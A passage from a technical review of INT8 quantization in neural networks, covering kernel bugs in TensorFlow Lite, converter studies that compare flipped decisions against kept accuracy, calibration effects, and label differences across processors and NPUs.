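With the optimized kernels, the error jumped at the second layer, and in MobileNet v3 it jumped at the 13th. Both layers are depthwise convolutions. Qiu and colleagues concluded that the optimized depthwise kernel had a bug, because the reference kernels used the same weights and scales without any jump. Without that comparison, the jumps could also have been explained by the use of one weight scale per layer, which does the most damage in depthwise layers.

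MobileNet v3 had a second problem. Even with the reference kernels, its error peaked at layers 33, 44, 57, 64, 77 and 87, among others. These are average-pooling layers, which replace each channel with its average. MobileNet v3 uses these averages inside its blocks to weight each channel, so a wrong average rescales a whole channel. MobileNet v2's blocks have no such layers.

The evidence for a coding fault is weaker here. Both sets of kernels read the same scales from the file, so a badly chosen scale for the pooling layers could produce the same peaks. Qiu and colleagues say the operation malfunctions but do not identify the error in its code. MobileNet v2 averages its channels once, just before its final layer, and worked with the reference kernels, so the fault cannot have affected every kind of averaging.

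Both integer versions had the pooling problem, so comparing them only with each other could easily have missed it. The problem became visible in the comparison with the original floating-point network.

The comparison takes little time or storage. Saving every layer's output took 16 seconds and 51 megabytes for MobileNet v2 on a Pixel 4, and 70 seconds and 177 megabytes for DenseNet-121, a network with 429 layers. Comparing the saved outputs took a few seconds on a workstation. The test takes 13 lines of code with Qiu and colleagues' software and 265 without it.

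### What became of the two faults

Qiu and colleagues believed they were the first to find either problem. They reported both to the TensorFlow developers, who added them to their list of planned fixes, but the paper does not report a fix or a cause inside either kernel. They later presented the work at the machine learning systems conference MLSys, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award. *ML-EXray MLsys'22 Code Release* (2022) made the comparison software public. The results are for TensorFlow Lite as it was in 2021, so they are not evidence of a fault in its successor, LiteRT.

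### Why better scales would not have helped

A kernel can compute a wrong result from correct integers if a sum overflows. Suppose a kernel adds three products of 127 × 100, or 12,700 each. The sum, 38,100, fits in 32 bits. If the kernel mistakenly uses a signed 16-bit total, which can hold at most 32,767, the sum wraps around to 38,100 − 65,536 = −27,436. A ReLU then turns what should be a large positive output into 0. If this happens to the same channels for every photograph, later layers receive the same values whatever the photograph shows.

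Qiu and colleagues say the two sets of kernels probably disagree mainly because they handle overflow differently, but the paper does not trace the depthwise fault to overflow. In the example, the weights and activations are exact, but the error is larger than the correct answer. A finer scale, better calibration images or separate scales for each channel would not prevent this error.

The usual simulation of INT8 would not reveal the fault either, because it never runs the phone's integer kernels. A network could pass this test on a workstation and then give constant output on the phone.

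### The same test on microcontrollers in 2026

Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, made a similar comparison on two small chips. Yadav converted image classifiers to INT8 and checked whether their outputs on each chip exactly matched those of TensorFlow Lite's reference kernels on an ordinary computer. To locate any disagreement, Yadav compared checksums, short numbers each computed from all of a layer's outputs. A checksum shows whether two layers' outputs match exactly but not how far apart they are.

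A MobileNet v2 with 0.42 million weights crashed a board with Espressif's ESP32-S3 chip because the optimized depthwise kernel in Espressif's library wrote past the end of the memory set aside for it. After Yadav patched the kernel, all 52 checksums for the convolution and depthwise layers matched. A newer release of the library does not have this fault, although the description of the code change that removed it does not mention the fault.

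Yadav then tested the newer kernels on array shapes that these networks do not use and found three more defects. One was in a pooling kernel, which ignored the lower limit of its built-in activation function for some channel counts. The kernels passed 318 of 328 tests as released and all 328 after Yadav's fixes. Espressif's library now includes the pooling fix, and the company has said the other two fixes will come in its next release.

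On the RP2040, the chip in the Raspberry Pi Pico, nothing crashed, but the outputs differed from the reference. The first difference appeared at the average-pooling layer near the end. On 20 photographs, the smallest network's outputs matched the reference exactly for only 5, and its label differed for 2. Each set of outputs still converted to probabilities that added up to one, so nothing looked wrong. Yadav did not find the cause, and there is no evidence that it is the same fault that Qiu and colleagues found in pooling layers in 2021.

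Yadav also shows that a match on the final output can mislead. When the MobileNet v2 on the ESP32-S3 classified 20 photographs, 111 of its 120 reference output values were at the INT8 limits of −128 or 127. Many different calculations would produce those values, so matching them is weak evidence that the calculation was correct. Before the softmax, none of the 120 values was at a limit, and all of them matched.

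Correct kernels can round differently, so an accuracy difference between TensorFlow Lite's optimized and reference INT8 kernels is not always a bug, although Qiu and colleagues treated it as one. When Yadav scored 430 INT8 models with the default kernels and again with the reference kernels, the average difference was 0.009 points, with a standard deviation of 0.753 points. A small difference is a reason to check the layers, but a fall to chance level almost certainly has a more serious cause than rounding.

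### How common such faults are

Several studies count failures in converting and deploying networks, but none of them reports faulty integer kernels as a separate category.

Most reported failures are easy to notice. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 closed bug reports about programs that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. Crashes made up 56% of the reports, and 33% concerned converted models that ran but gave wrong results. About three quarters of the failures arose in the stage that replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent.

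Silent failures are also a minority on phones. In *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2021) collected 304 faults that developers using TensorFlow Lite or Core ML, Apple's equivalent, had described on Stack Overflow and GitHub. Of these faults, 36.2% appeared only when the app ran the model, and 35.5% of those (about 39 faults, or 13% of the total) gave unexpected results without an error message. One reported symptom was getting the same result for any input. The true share of silent faults could be higher, because Chen and colleagues excluded bugs in the frameworks themselves, such as faulty kernels.

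Developers fixed about half of those 39 faults by correcting the code that prepares the model's input or interprets its output. Such mistakes can look like damage from quantization. Qiu and colleagues introduced four of them, one at a time, into apps running FP32 image classifiers:

| Mistake in preparing the photograph | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Different method of resizing | 1 to 3 points |
| Red and blue channels swapped | 7 to 19 points |
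| Pixel values scaled to the wrong range | up to about 20 points |
| Photograph rotated by 90 degrees | 21 to 39 points |

A developer who compares the original network's accuracy on a workstation with the INT8 network's accuracy on a phone could wrongly blame any of these losses on INT8. Running the FP32 network in the same app distinguishes a mistake in the app from a loss caused by INT8, because the mistake would also lower the FP32 network's accuracy.

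Bug reports show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often a conversion fails. Jajal and colleagues measured this by converting published models to ONNX and comparing the outputs before and after. About 1% of the models gave different outputs, as did 9% of 3,544 networks that a program had assembled at random from valid operations. These rates include differences too small to matter, because any output change above 0.0000001 counted.

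Of the 320 mismatched random networks, 312 contained a sequence of operations that never occurred in a correctly converted one. The individual operations did not predict failure, so a converter can handle every operation correctly on its own and still fail on an unusual combination. The converters' own test models contained few of these sequences. The random networks used only FP32, so the experiment did not test integer kernels.

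A smaller experiment found more problems. Louloudakis, Rajan and colleagues (2023) converted MobileNet v2, ResNet-101 and Inception v3 between four frameworks, including TensorFlow Lite. Some conversions crashed, and the worst one changed every label. Jajal and colleagues cite work by the same group in which 10 of 36 conversions failed. Results from only three networks are weak evidence of how often conversion fails for others.

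In Jajal and colleagues' survey, 32 of the 54 engineers who answered the question had run into problems with ONNX, and 19 of those 32 mentioned performance differences between the original and converted models. Only about 4% of the people contacted took part, and those who had run into problems may have been more likely to reply.

Recent evidence comes mostly from software for language models. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in the engines that run these models on servers. Lower scores on standard tests were the most common symptom (43.8%), and faulty kernels were the cause in 24.5% of cases. These figures cover all kernels, not just integer ones, and include only errors that someone noticed and reported. For small models, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* followed the converters' documented instructions and found five defects. Each prevented some model from being converted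 or run, so none led to silently wrong answers in its results.

### Constant output in developer forums

In *Same output for all inputs using INT8 engine file*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user describes converting a model to INT8 with TensorRT, the company's software for running networks on its graphics chips. The conversion finished without any reported problems, but the model gave the same output for every image in a standard photo dataset. An FP16 version made with the same command worked. The user's command did not specify any calibration images, so poor activation ranges are one possible cause. However, a second user reported the same problem with a calibrated ResNet-50. Nobody in the thread confirmed a cause for either case.

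*Export with int8 quantization gives 0 at the output*, a thread on the Ultralytics forum, describes a user's modified YOLO object-detection network. The static INT8 version always returned 0 for its detections, while the floating-point and dynamically quantized versions worked. Someone who replied suspected the user's modified layers and found that static conversion worked on their own computer. The thread ended without an explanation.

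Correct kernels could also produce this symptom. If a single output array holds both positions of up to 640 pixels and confidence scores between 0 and 1, one scale for the whole array has steps of about 2.5, so every score rounds to 0. The thread does not show whether the user's model stored its outputs this way.

These threads show that developers still encounter the symptom, but they give little evidence of how often it occurs or why. People post when something fails and often leave out details that would help identify the cause. Neither thread includes a layer-by-layer comparison with the floating-point model, which could have shown where the outputs stopped depending on the image.

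## Five models through four converters

In November 2026, independent researcher Sharven Rane converted five public models with four converters, following their documented recipes, and compared each converted model's answers with the original's, input by input. The study, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, measures what a developer can expect after following the instructions, which bug reports and forum posts don't show because they describe conversions that went wrong.

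Four of the models classify images. MobileNetV3 Large and EfficientNet-B0 are compact networks, ResNet-50 is larger, and DeiT-tiny is a small transformer. The fifth, DistilBERT, is a small language model that labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. Rane tested the image models on 7,854 photographs and DistilBERT on 1,938 sentences. The photographs came from only twenty ImageNet classes, ten easy ones and ten dog breeds, but the image models chose among all 1,000 labels.

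LiteRT and ExecuTorch run models mainly on phones. PyTorch's developers, who make ExecuTorch, list Instagram and WhatsApp among the apps that use it. ONNX Runtime and TensorRT run mostly on servers. For the image networks, each converter's main INT8 recipe was static quantization with one weight scale per channel, calibrated on 256 training images. Rane prepared every input once and gave all versions the same numbers, so differences in resizing or colour order could not cause flips.

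Before the main runs, Rane fixed three claims in writing, along with the thresholds for judging them:

- At least half of the image recipes that kept their accuracy would still flip more than 1% of decisions.
- Flips would occur at small margins under every image recipe, and different converters would flip largely the same inputs.
- A test of 200 inputs, chosen from the original model alone, would catch the altered conversions.

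A recipe "kept its accuracy" if the whole 95% interval for the change in accuracy lay within one percentage point of zero. Of the three claims, only the one about margins failed.

### Conversions to FP32

Decisions can also flip because the measurement is unstable, so Rane first compared the original models with themselves. A second run gave identical logits. No decision changed with a larger batch, a single processor thread, a newer PyTorch release or a GPU.

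Rane then converted the models without lowering their precision. Seven FP32 set-ups for each of the five models gave 34 conversions instead of 35, because one combination was too slow to run. All 34 made the same decisions as the original models, and no logit changed by more than 0.0045.

The true flip rate could be above zero even though the tests found no flips. If a conversion flipped a share *f* of all inputs, the chance of seeing no flips among *n* of them would be (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/n, which is 0.04% for the photographs and 0.15% for the sentences, so higher rates are unlikely. These converters can translate the models faithfully, so the flips in the INT8 versions must come from quantization or from the integer kernels.

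TensorRT's default FP32 setting changed some decisions because it allows the chip to use TF32, which rounds FP32 numbers to 10 significand bits before multiplying them. It flipped 9 decisions for MobileNetV3, 5 for DeiT, 3 for EfficientNet and 1 for ResNet-50. FP16 flipped 10 to 26 decisions per image network, at most 0.33%. DistilBERT had no flips with FP32 or FP16.

### Kept accuracy, changed answers

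The table gives the results for the main INT8 recipe of each converter on the image networks. The last column compares two INT8 versions made with the same recipe but different calibration images.

| Network | Converter | Decisions flipped | Accuracy change (points) | Disagreement between two calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 1.60% |
| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | 1.73% |
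| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 3.44% |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 | 6.57% |
| DeiT-tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 | 4.16% |
| DeiT-tiny | ONNX Runtime | 9.73% | −0.80 | 11.18% |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 | 9.33% |
| MobileNetV3 | LiteRT | 10.68% | −2.76 | 9.63% |
| MobileNetV3 | ONNX Runtime | 26.48% | −13.81 | 29.25% |
| MobileNetV3 | TensorRT | 73.07% | −55.35 | 76.17% |
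| EfficientNet-B0 | ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 | 12.55% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | LiteRT | 17.44% | −9.60 | 12.29% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ONNX Runtime | 72.93% | −59.69 | 67.90% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 | 93.54% |

Four of the 14 recipes kept their accuracy: three for ResNet-50 and the LiteRT recipe for DeiT. These four flipped between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions. The ONNX Runtime recipe for DeiT lost 0.80 points, but the interval for its loss extends to 1.31 points, so it is not counted among the four.

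The ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50 had the smallest accuracy change of the three but the most flips, with about 320 answers changed. It got 114 photographs wrong that the original had right and 102 right that the original had wrong, a net loss of 12. On roughly 104 other photographs, both versions were wrong but gave different labels.

In a typical example from Rane, the original ResNet-50 labelled a photograph a golden retriever with a probability of 0.14, ahead of cocker spaniel at 0.12. The LiteRT version labelled it a cocker spaniel with a probability of 0.16, ahead of golden retriever at 0.12. Both top probabilities were low, but a user would see a different breed after conversion.

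Older tools showed the same pattern. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, tested eight networks with TensorFlow Lite and Apple's Core ML. The 8-bit TensorFlow Lite version of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, gave a different answer from the original model on 456 of 10,000 images, though its accuracy was 0.04 points higher.

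Hu and colleagues also tested inputs that differed from the training data, such as images with added fog or blur. In 241 of 294 comparisons, these inputs produced more flips than the ordinary test set. The largest increase was in a small network that reads handwritten digits, from 14 flips among 10,000 ordinary images to 542 with fog. Flip rates measured on clean test photographs may therefore be lower than the rates on photographs that users take.

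### Why EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 broke

Converting the same EfficientNet weights changed 17% of decisions with ExecuTorch and 98% with TensorRT. Using a separate weight scale for each channel fixed much of the damage in the older MobileNets but was not enough for EfficientNet.

One likely reason is the range of the activations. EfficientNet uses a function called swish in place of the ReLU:

swish(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

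Swish has no upper limit, and for negative inputs it returns small negative values, never below about −0.28. *Higher accuracy on vision models with EfficientNet-Lite* (Liu, 2020) reports that EfficientNet's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75% to 46% in Google's first 8-bit conversion. The network's output array ranged from −168 to 204. Dividing that range into 255 steps makes each step 1.46, so every value smaller than 0.73 in magnitude rounds to zero, including every negative value that swish produces. Google replaced swish with ReLU6, which limits values to between 0 and 6. The 8-bit network then scored 74.4%, compared with 75.1% in floating point.

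The rule for choosing activation ranges also matters. Wu and colleagues quantized EfficientNet-b0 with several such rules, always using one weight scale per channel. The original model scored 76.85%. The 8-bit version scored 22.3% when the ranges covered the largest value seen in calibration, and 72.06% when they were chosen to preserve the distribution of values. Leaving the inputs of the 10 most sensitive of its 82 layers in floating point raised the second score to 76.35%. Rane's ONNX Runtime recipe used the smallest and largest values, so other settings might have preserved much of the model's accuracy.

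TensorRT's recipe centred its activation ranges on zero. Swish outputs can reach large positive values but never fall below about −0.28, so a centred range leaves most of the negative integers unused. This probably added to the accuracy loss, although the experiment did not test it separately.

Rane also looked for a single type of operation that caused the flips. In the ONNX Runtime versions, Rane kept one type of operation at a time in floating point and counted how many flips this repaired. Some flips disappear by chance whenever the scales change, so Rane compared each result with the share that a new calibration sample alone repaired.

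| Network | Most effective operation to keep in floating point | Flips repaired | Flips repaired by new calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolution | 49% | 10% |
| MobileNetV3 | Multiplications in its activation functions and channel weighting | 61% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | Additions in residual connections | 61% | 41% |
| DeiT-tiny | Additions | 55% | 46% |

Convolution accounts for more flips than any other operation in EfficientNet, but only half of them. In DeiT, keeping the best single operation in floating point did little better than using a new calibration sample. Keeping an operation in floating point also created new flips, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of where the errors arise.

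A similar split between networks appeared on a different chip. Piechocki, Capotondi and Kraft (2026), in *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator*, ran 8-bit networks on the Hailo-8L, a low-power accelerator. They retrained the last layers in FP32 on the accelerator's output to classify small images into 100 categories. ResNet-18 scored 64.62%, against 64.68% with the whole network in FP32, and EfficientNet-Lite, which omits swish, gained almost two points. MobileNetV3 fell from 68.26% to 55.53%, even with the best of several repair methods. FastViT, which uses attention, fell from 71.19% to 50.19%.

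They link the accuracy loss to attention and to hard-swish, the simplified version of swish in MobileNetV3. Attention alone cannot explain it, since DeiT also uses attention and kept its accuracy under LiteRT. The loss also depended on the task. On photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, MobileNetV3 lost only 1.9 points.

### Did EfficientNet collapse onto one label?

TensorRT's EfficientNet lost 84 points, but that does not reveal which labels it gave. The flip rate does limit its remaining accuracy. It could be right only where it agreed with a correct original, which is at most 1.87% of the photographs, or where the original was wrong. If the original's accuracy is *a* and the converted model's is *c*, then

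c ≤ 1.87% + (100% − a), with a = c + 84.25%

This gives c ≤ 8.8%, which is consistent with a collapse onto one label. The twenty classes are about equally common, so a model that always gave one of their labels would score about 5%, and one that always gave any other label would score 0%.

However, the two TensorRT versions of EfficientNet, which were calibrated differently, agreed on about 6.5% of the photographs. If each version had always given a single label, they would have agreed on every photograph or on none, so at least one of them gave more than one label. They could still have used only a few labels each. The published results do not include label counts, which would settle the question.

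### DistilBERT under a static recipe

DistilBERT mostly converted well:

| INT8 recipe | Decisions flipped | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ExecuTorch, dynamic | 0.26% | +0.05 |
| LiteRT, 8-bit weights with floating-point activations | 0.67% | +0.05 |
| ONNX Runtime, dynamic | 1.75% | −0.93 |
| LiteRT, static | 2.12% | −0.26 |
| ONNX Runtime, static | 47.16% | −38.49 |

ONNX Runtime's guide recommends dynamic quantization for transformers, so its static recipe goes against that advice. Static quantization can still work, since LiteRT's static version lost only 0.26 points. Rane does not identify why ONNX Runtime's version failed.

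With two labels, every flip turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so the 914 flips and the net loss of 746 right answers mean that 830 answers became wrong and 84 became right. Hugging Face's model card, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, gives the original model's accuracy as 91.3% on the standard test, which is the source of some of Rane's sentences. If the original scored about the same on all of Rane's sentences, the static version scored about 53% and flipped 47% of the original's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones.

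The other 1,066 sentences come from TensorFlow's *rotten_tomatoes*, which has 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences in total. On a balanced two-label set like this, a constant answer and random guessing would both score about 50%. The static DistilBERT scored close to that, but Rane does not report which labels it gave. Two static versions calibrated on different samples disagreed on 26.6% of sentences, so at least one of them used both labels.

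### Redrawing the calibration images

The last column of the image table shows how much the choice of calibration images matters. Rane repeated each conversion with a second set of 256 images, none of them in the first set, and compared the two INT8 versions. For ONNX Runtime's ResNet-50, their predictions differed on 3.44% of photographs, almost as many as the 4.07% on which the first version differed from the original.

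This happens because the calibration images set the scales. Suppose a layer's smallest activation is zero and its largest is 12.0 in one sample and 13.5 in the other. The steps are then 12/255 = 0.0471 and 13.5/255 = 0.0529. An activation of 1.00 becomes 0.988 in the first version and 1.006 in the second. These differences add up over many layers, so the two versions can label a photograph differently when its top two labels are nearly tied.

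A rough calculation separates the errors that the two versions share from those that depend on the calibration sample. Small errors flip decisions at a rate roughly proportional to their typical size. If the two versions had unrelated errors, the difference between them would have twice the variance, and they would disagree with each other √2 (about 1.4) times as often as either disagrees with the original. On ResNet-50 this ratio was only 0.66 to 0.85. By this estimate, the calibration sample accounts for between a fifth and a third of the error variance. The shared errors must include weight rounding, which does not depend on the calibration images. For DeiT the ratio was about 1.14, which puts the calibration sample's share at about two thirds.

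A single INT8 version therefore gives only an approximate flip rate for its recipe. Rane used two samples per recipe, enough to show the variation but too few to average it out.

Earlier studies converted each model more times. *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* (2023) converted each of several image networks 50 times with different random calibration images and tracked the accuracy on each class separately. *Jumping through Local Minima* (2023) reports 12 conversions of a vision transformer to 8 bits. Three scored higher than the full-precision model, while two had poor accuracy, which the paper attributes to the choice of calibration images.

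Averages can hide the effect of the calibration sample. With *LoopQuant* (2026), a method for transformers that run the same layers several times, perplexity differed by only about 0.02 across five random calibration samples. The five versions may still have given different answers, because perplexity, like accuracy, can stay nearly the same while individual answers change.

### Why the claim about margins failed

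Rane expected flips to occur mainly where the original model was nearly undecided, as the theory of small rounding errors predicts. He measured this by the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the top two labels. To test the claim, Rane calculated the chance that a randomly chosen flipped input had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one. A value of 0.5 would mean the margin is useless for predicting flips, and 1 would mean it separates flipped from unflipped inputs perfectly. For the claim to hold, this value had to be at least 0.85 for every main image recipe.

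ResNet-50 ranged from 0.90 to 0.97 and DeiT from 0.92 to 0.96. In the LiteRT version of DeiT, 84% of the flips were among the 10% of photographs with the smallest margins. MobileNetV3 ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 and EfficientNet from 0.63 to 0.84, so the claim failed for both.

The EfficientNet converted by TensorRT changed 98% of its predictions, so it must have changed most of the confident ones too. Its numerical errors were no longer small compared with the margins.

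The claim also required each pair of converters to flip the same inputs at least three times as often as expected by chance. If two converters flip shares *a* and *b* of the inputs, the expected overlap by chance is a × b, and the largest possible overlap is the smaller of *a* and *b*. The ratio of actual to expected overlap therefore cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger share. At a flip rate of 98% the limit is 1.02, and any rate above a third makes a ratio of three impossible, so this part of the claim could not have held for the most badly damaged versions.

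Where accuracy held up better, the converters did flip many of the same photographs. For ResNet-50, every pair of converters shared flips at least 6.8 times as often as expected by chance. For ExecuTorch and LiteRT, which use similar kernels, the ratio was 31.8, so ExecuTorch also flipped about 79% of the photographs that LiteRT flipped.

In the earlier study by Hu and colleagues, most flips had small margins, but 238 had an original margin above 0.95, meaning the model had been almost certain. All 238 came from 8-bit TensorFlow Lite versions, and 226 came from the networks trained on CIFAR-10.

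### A test with 200 doubtful inputs

Rane proposes a check that needs little compute and no correct labels. A developer runs the original model on a pool of inputs, here 2,000 from the training data, and keeps the 200 with the smallest margins. After each conversion, they run the new version on these 200 and flag it if any answer differs from the original model's.

The check flagged all 40 image conversions and all 6 text conversions that had flipped at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test. It raised no false alarms on 35 FP32 conversions that had flipped no decisions, as expected, because a version that matches the original on thousands of inputs will almost certainly match it on 200 more.

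Testing 200 random inputs revealed flips in 38 of the 40 image conversions and 4 of the 6 text conversions. If a conversion flips predictions on 0.5% of ordinary inputs, the chance that 200 random inputs contain no flip is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. At a flip rate of 2.4%, the chance is less than 1%. Doubtful inputs make flips easier to detect because their predictions change much more often. LiteRT's ResNet-50 changed its prediction on 51 of the 200 doubtful photographs and 10 of 200 random ones.

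The simple rule does not separate harmless conversions from broken ones. It flagged both the INT8 versions of ResNet-50 that kept their accuracy and the EfficientNet that lost 84 points. The flip rate, the share of answers that change, is more informative. Across 75 image conversions, the flip rate on the 200 inputs ranked the conversions almost exactly as the full test did, with a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical order. With random inputs, the correlation was 0.958.

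The score of 40 out of 40 also leaves out eight mild cases, the TF32 and FP16 versions, which flipped between 0.01% and 0.33% of decisions. The 40 conversions use only four networks and the same photographs, so they are not 40 independent tests. Perfect detection on new networks is plausible but not established.

*Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (Kotla and Gomez, 2026) supports the broader idea of comparing outputs without labels. Kotla and Gomez converted four networks that classify growths on mammograms as malignant or benign from FP32 to INT8. For each image, they compared the two versions' probabilities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are identical. Across three training runs of ResNet-50, the INT8 version was right on 30.1% of images with a similarity below 0.8 and on 70.8% of the rest.

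That result follows from there being only two labels. When two models disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies on those images add up to 100%. On the low-similarity images, ResNet-50 scored 70.1% in FP32 and 30.7% in INT8, and each of the other three networks had two scores that added up to between 97% and 100%. Nearly all of these images must therefore be flips. For three of the four networks, the original was right far more often than the INT8 version, but Wide ResNet-50's scores were close, at 52.4% in FP32 and 44.6% in INT8.

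The comparison also worked better than the INT8 model's own confidence. Kotla and Gomez ranked the images by each measure and compared accuracy on the lowest quarter with accuracy on the rest. For ResNet-50, the gap was 30.3 points with the comparison and 17.4 with confidence. The comparison requires running the original model as well, which a small device may be unable to do, but a developer can do this once before release, as with Rane's 200 inputs.

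### How far the results apply

Rane ran the experiment alone, and an AI assistant helped write the code and text. Scripts generated every number from saved outputs. Rane fixed the claims in advance, which made it harder to choose favourable results afterwards. One claim failed, and Rane reported the failure in full, which adds some credibility.

The finding that accuracy can hold while more than 2% of answers change is based on four recipes, three of them for one network. Converter defects excluded the ExecuTorch and TensorRT versions of DeiT, which might have supported or weakened the finding. However, Hu and colleagues found the same effect in other networks, so the general result does not depend on this experiment.

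The exact percentages are less likely to carry over. The photographs cover only 2% of ImageNet's classes, and Rane expects more flips on the full set. Kotla and Gomez's ResNet-50 lost 6.5 points on mammograms, although ResNet-50 usually loses much less on ImageNet. Rane also used each converter's default recipe, so the results don't show the best each converter can do. More calibration images, a different rule for setting the ranges or a few layers left in floating point would probably have reduced the damage to EfficientNet and MobileNetV3.

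Rane did not test any models on a phone. ExecuTorch and LiteRT ran on an x86 processor, the kind found in most desktop computers and servers, with kernels from the same families that phones use. Kernels for the ARM processors in phones may round differently, and Rane does not know whether this would raise or lower the flip rates. Rane also converted models for Core ML but could not run them, because they require Apple's operating system.

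## The same model on different processors

Moving an INT8 model to another processor can change its answers even if the weights, scales and input images stay the same. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, measured this effect, which Rane's experiment left open. Shin converted ResNet-50 to INT8 once, stored the scales in the file, and ran that file on several processors. The table shows how many of 1,000 photographs got the same label on two processors.

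| Processors compared | Integer kernels | FP32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 and the ARM processor of an NVIDIA Jetson board | Same | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and an older ARM chip (Cortex-A53) | Different | 1,000 | 965 |
| Older ARM chip and an Intel Core i9 | Different | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and the Core i9 | Different | 1,000 | 958 |
| The Jetson's graphics chip and its ARM processor | Different | 1,000 | 961 |

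Between 3.5% and 4.2% of labels changed wherever the kernels differed. Converting Rane's ResNet-50 from FP32 to INT8 changed 2.4% to 4.1% of its labels without reducing its accuracy. The two experiments used different photographs, but they suggest that changing the processor can alter about as many labels as the conversion. Accuracy is a poor indicator of these changes, since the INT8 network scored 76.2% on the Jetson's graphics chip and 75.0% on its ARM processor.

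Shin tested one unit of each chip, and the processors ran different versions of ONNX Runtime. The difference in versions is unlikely to explain the result, because the pair that agreed perfectly also ran different versions. However, only one pair shared a kernel, and Shin inferred the cause from the outputs without inspecting the kernels' code.

### Where two correct kernels can differ

An INT8 layer adds up its products in 32 bits. That sum is exact in any order, as long as it fits, so two correct kernels always get the same total. They can differ when they multiply the total by the scales and round it to the output type:

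| Choice | One kernel | Another kernel |
|---|---|---|
| How to round a tie | 6.5 becomes 6, the nearest even number | 6.5 becomes 7 |
| Whether to round or truncate | 7.9 becomes 8 | 7.9 becomes 7 |
| Whether to round once or twice | 7.48 becomes 7 | 7.48 becomes 7.5, then 8 |
| Precision of the scale | 0.01 in FP32 | 0.01001 in BF16 |
| Order of multiplication | (total × activation scale) × weight scale | total × (activation scale × weight scale) |

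The order matters only because each floating-point multiplication rounds its result. The results of the two orders can therefore differ in the last digit, which occasionally pushes a value across a rounding boundary.

In an 8-bit output, a different rounding choice usually changes a value by one step, or about 0.4% of the layer's range. An FP32 rounding difference is about one part in ten million, so it rarely grows large enough to exceed the margin and change the label. This fits Shin's finding that all the FP32 labels agreed. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small FP32 classifier with two sets of kernels on the same chip. The outputs differed for all 1,000 images, typically by about one part in 30,000, but each image's label stayed the same.

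### Different kernels that agree exactly

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also found INT8 kernels that use different instructions and still give identical results. They ran MobileNet v2 and a version of ResNet-50 in TensorFlow Lite on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Raspberry Pi 5. The Pi 5 has a dot-product instruction, which multiplies four pairs of 8-bit integers and adds the products in one step, while the Pi 4 needs several instructions for the same work. Speed measurements support the idea that the two chips ran different code, since INT8 ResNet-50 was about five times as fast as FP32 on the Pi 5 and no faster on the Pi 4.

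The outputs matched byte for byte on all 500 ImageNet photographs. On 50 of them, every intermediate array also matched, including the 32-bit totals (109 arrays in MobileNet v2 and 156 in ResNet-50). Compared with FP32, INT8 changed 40 of MobileNet v2's 500 labels and 34 of ResNet-50's, and it changed the same ones on both chips.

Different kernels can therefore give the same answers, although Shin's results might suggest otherwise. Both chips used kernels from the XNNPACK library, which probably rescales the totals the same way on each.

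Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's result seems to contradict Shin's. Using ONNX Runtime, they got identical INT8 outputs from a Cortex-A53 chip and a Raspberry Pi 5 on 1,000 images, while Shin found 35 labels that differed between the same two types of chip. Their network had only 12 layers, and INT8 sped it up by similar amounts on both chips (1.3 and 1.5 times), so both may have run the same kernel. In Shin's test, INT8 made the Raspberry Pi 5 1.8 times faster and the Cortex-A53 1.65 times slower, which suggests they ran different kernels. Neither study tested this explanation.

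### Accelerators with their own arithmetic

The neural processing units (NPUs) in phones and laptops vary more. Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues (2026) report in *MLVC* that an existing neural video codec, a program that compresses video using neural networks, produced completely corrupted pictures when an Apple NPU encoded the video and an Intel NPU decoded it. The sender and receiver have to compute exactly the same probabilities, or the receiver decodes the wrong values and passes the errors on to later frames. Quantizing the codec did not prevent the corruption.

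To find out why, they built a network with a single INT8 convolution and ran it on several devices with the same weights, scales and inputs. With the scales in FP32, the outputs on ordinary processors typically differed by at most 0.00002. Intel's NPU differed from those outputs by about 0.0004, and Apple's and Qualcomm's by about 0.009. When they stored the scales in FP16, ONNX Runtime's outputs on ordinary processors shifted by about 0.02, apparently because it truncates in that mode instead of rounding.

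An FP16 convolution varied much less across the same kinds of device, by at most 0.001. Pärnamaa and colleagues therefore used FP16 for their codec and redesigned it to tolerate small differences. They also note that some NPUs do not compute in INT8. Apple's chips before the M4, for example, emulate it with FP16 arithmetic.

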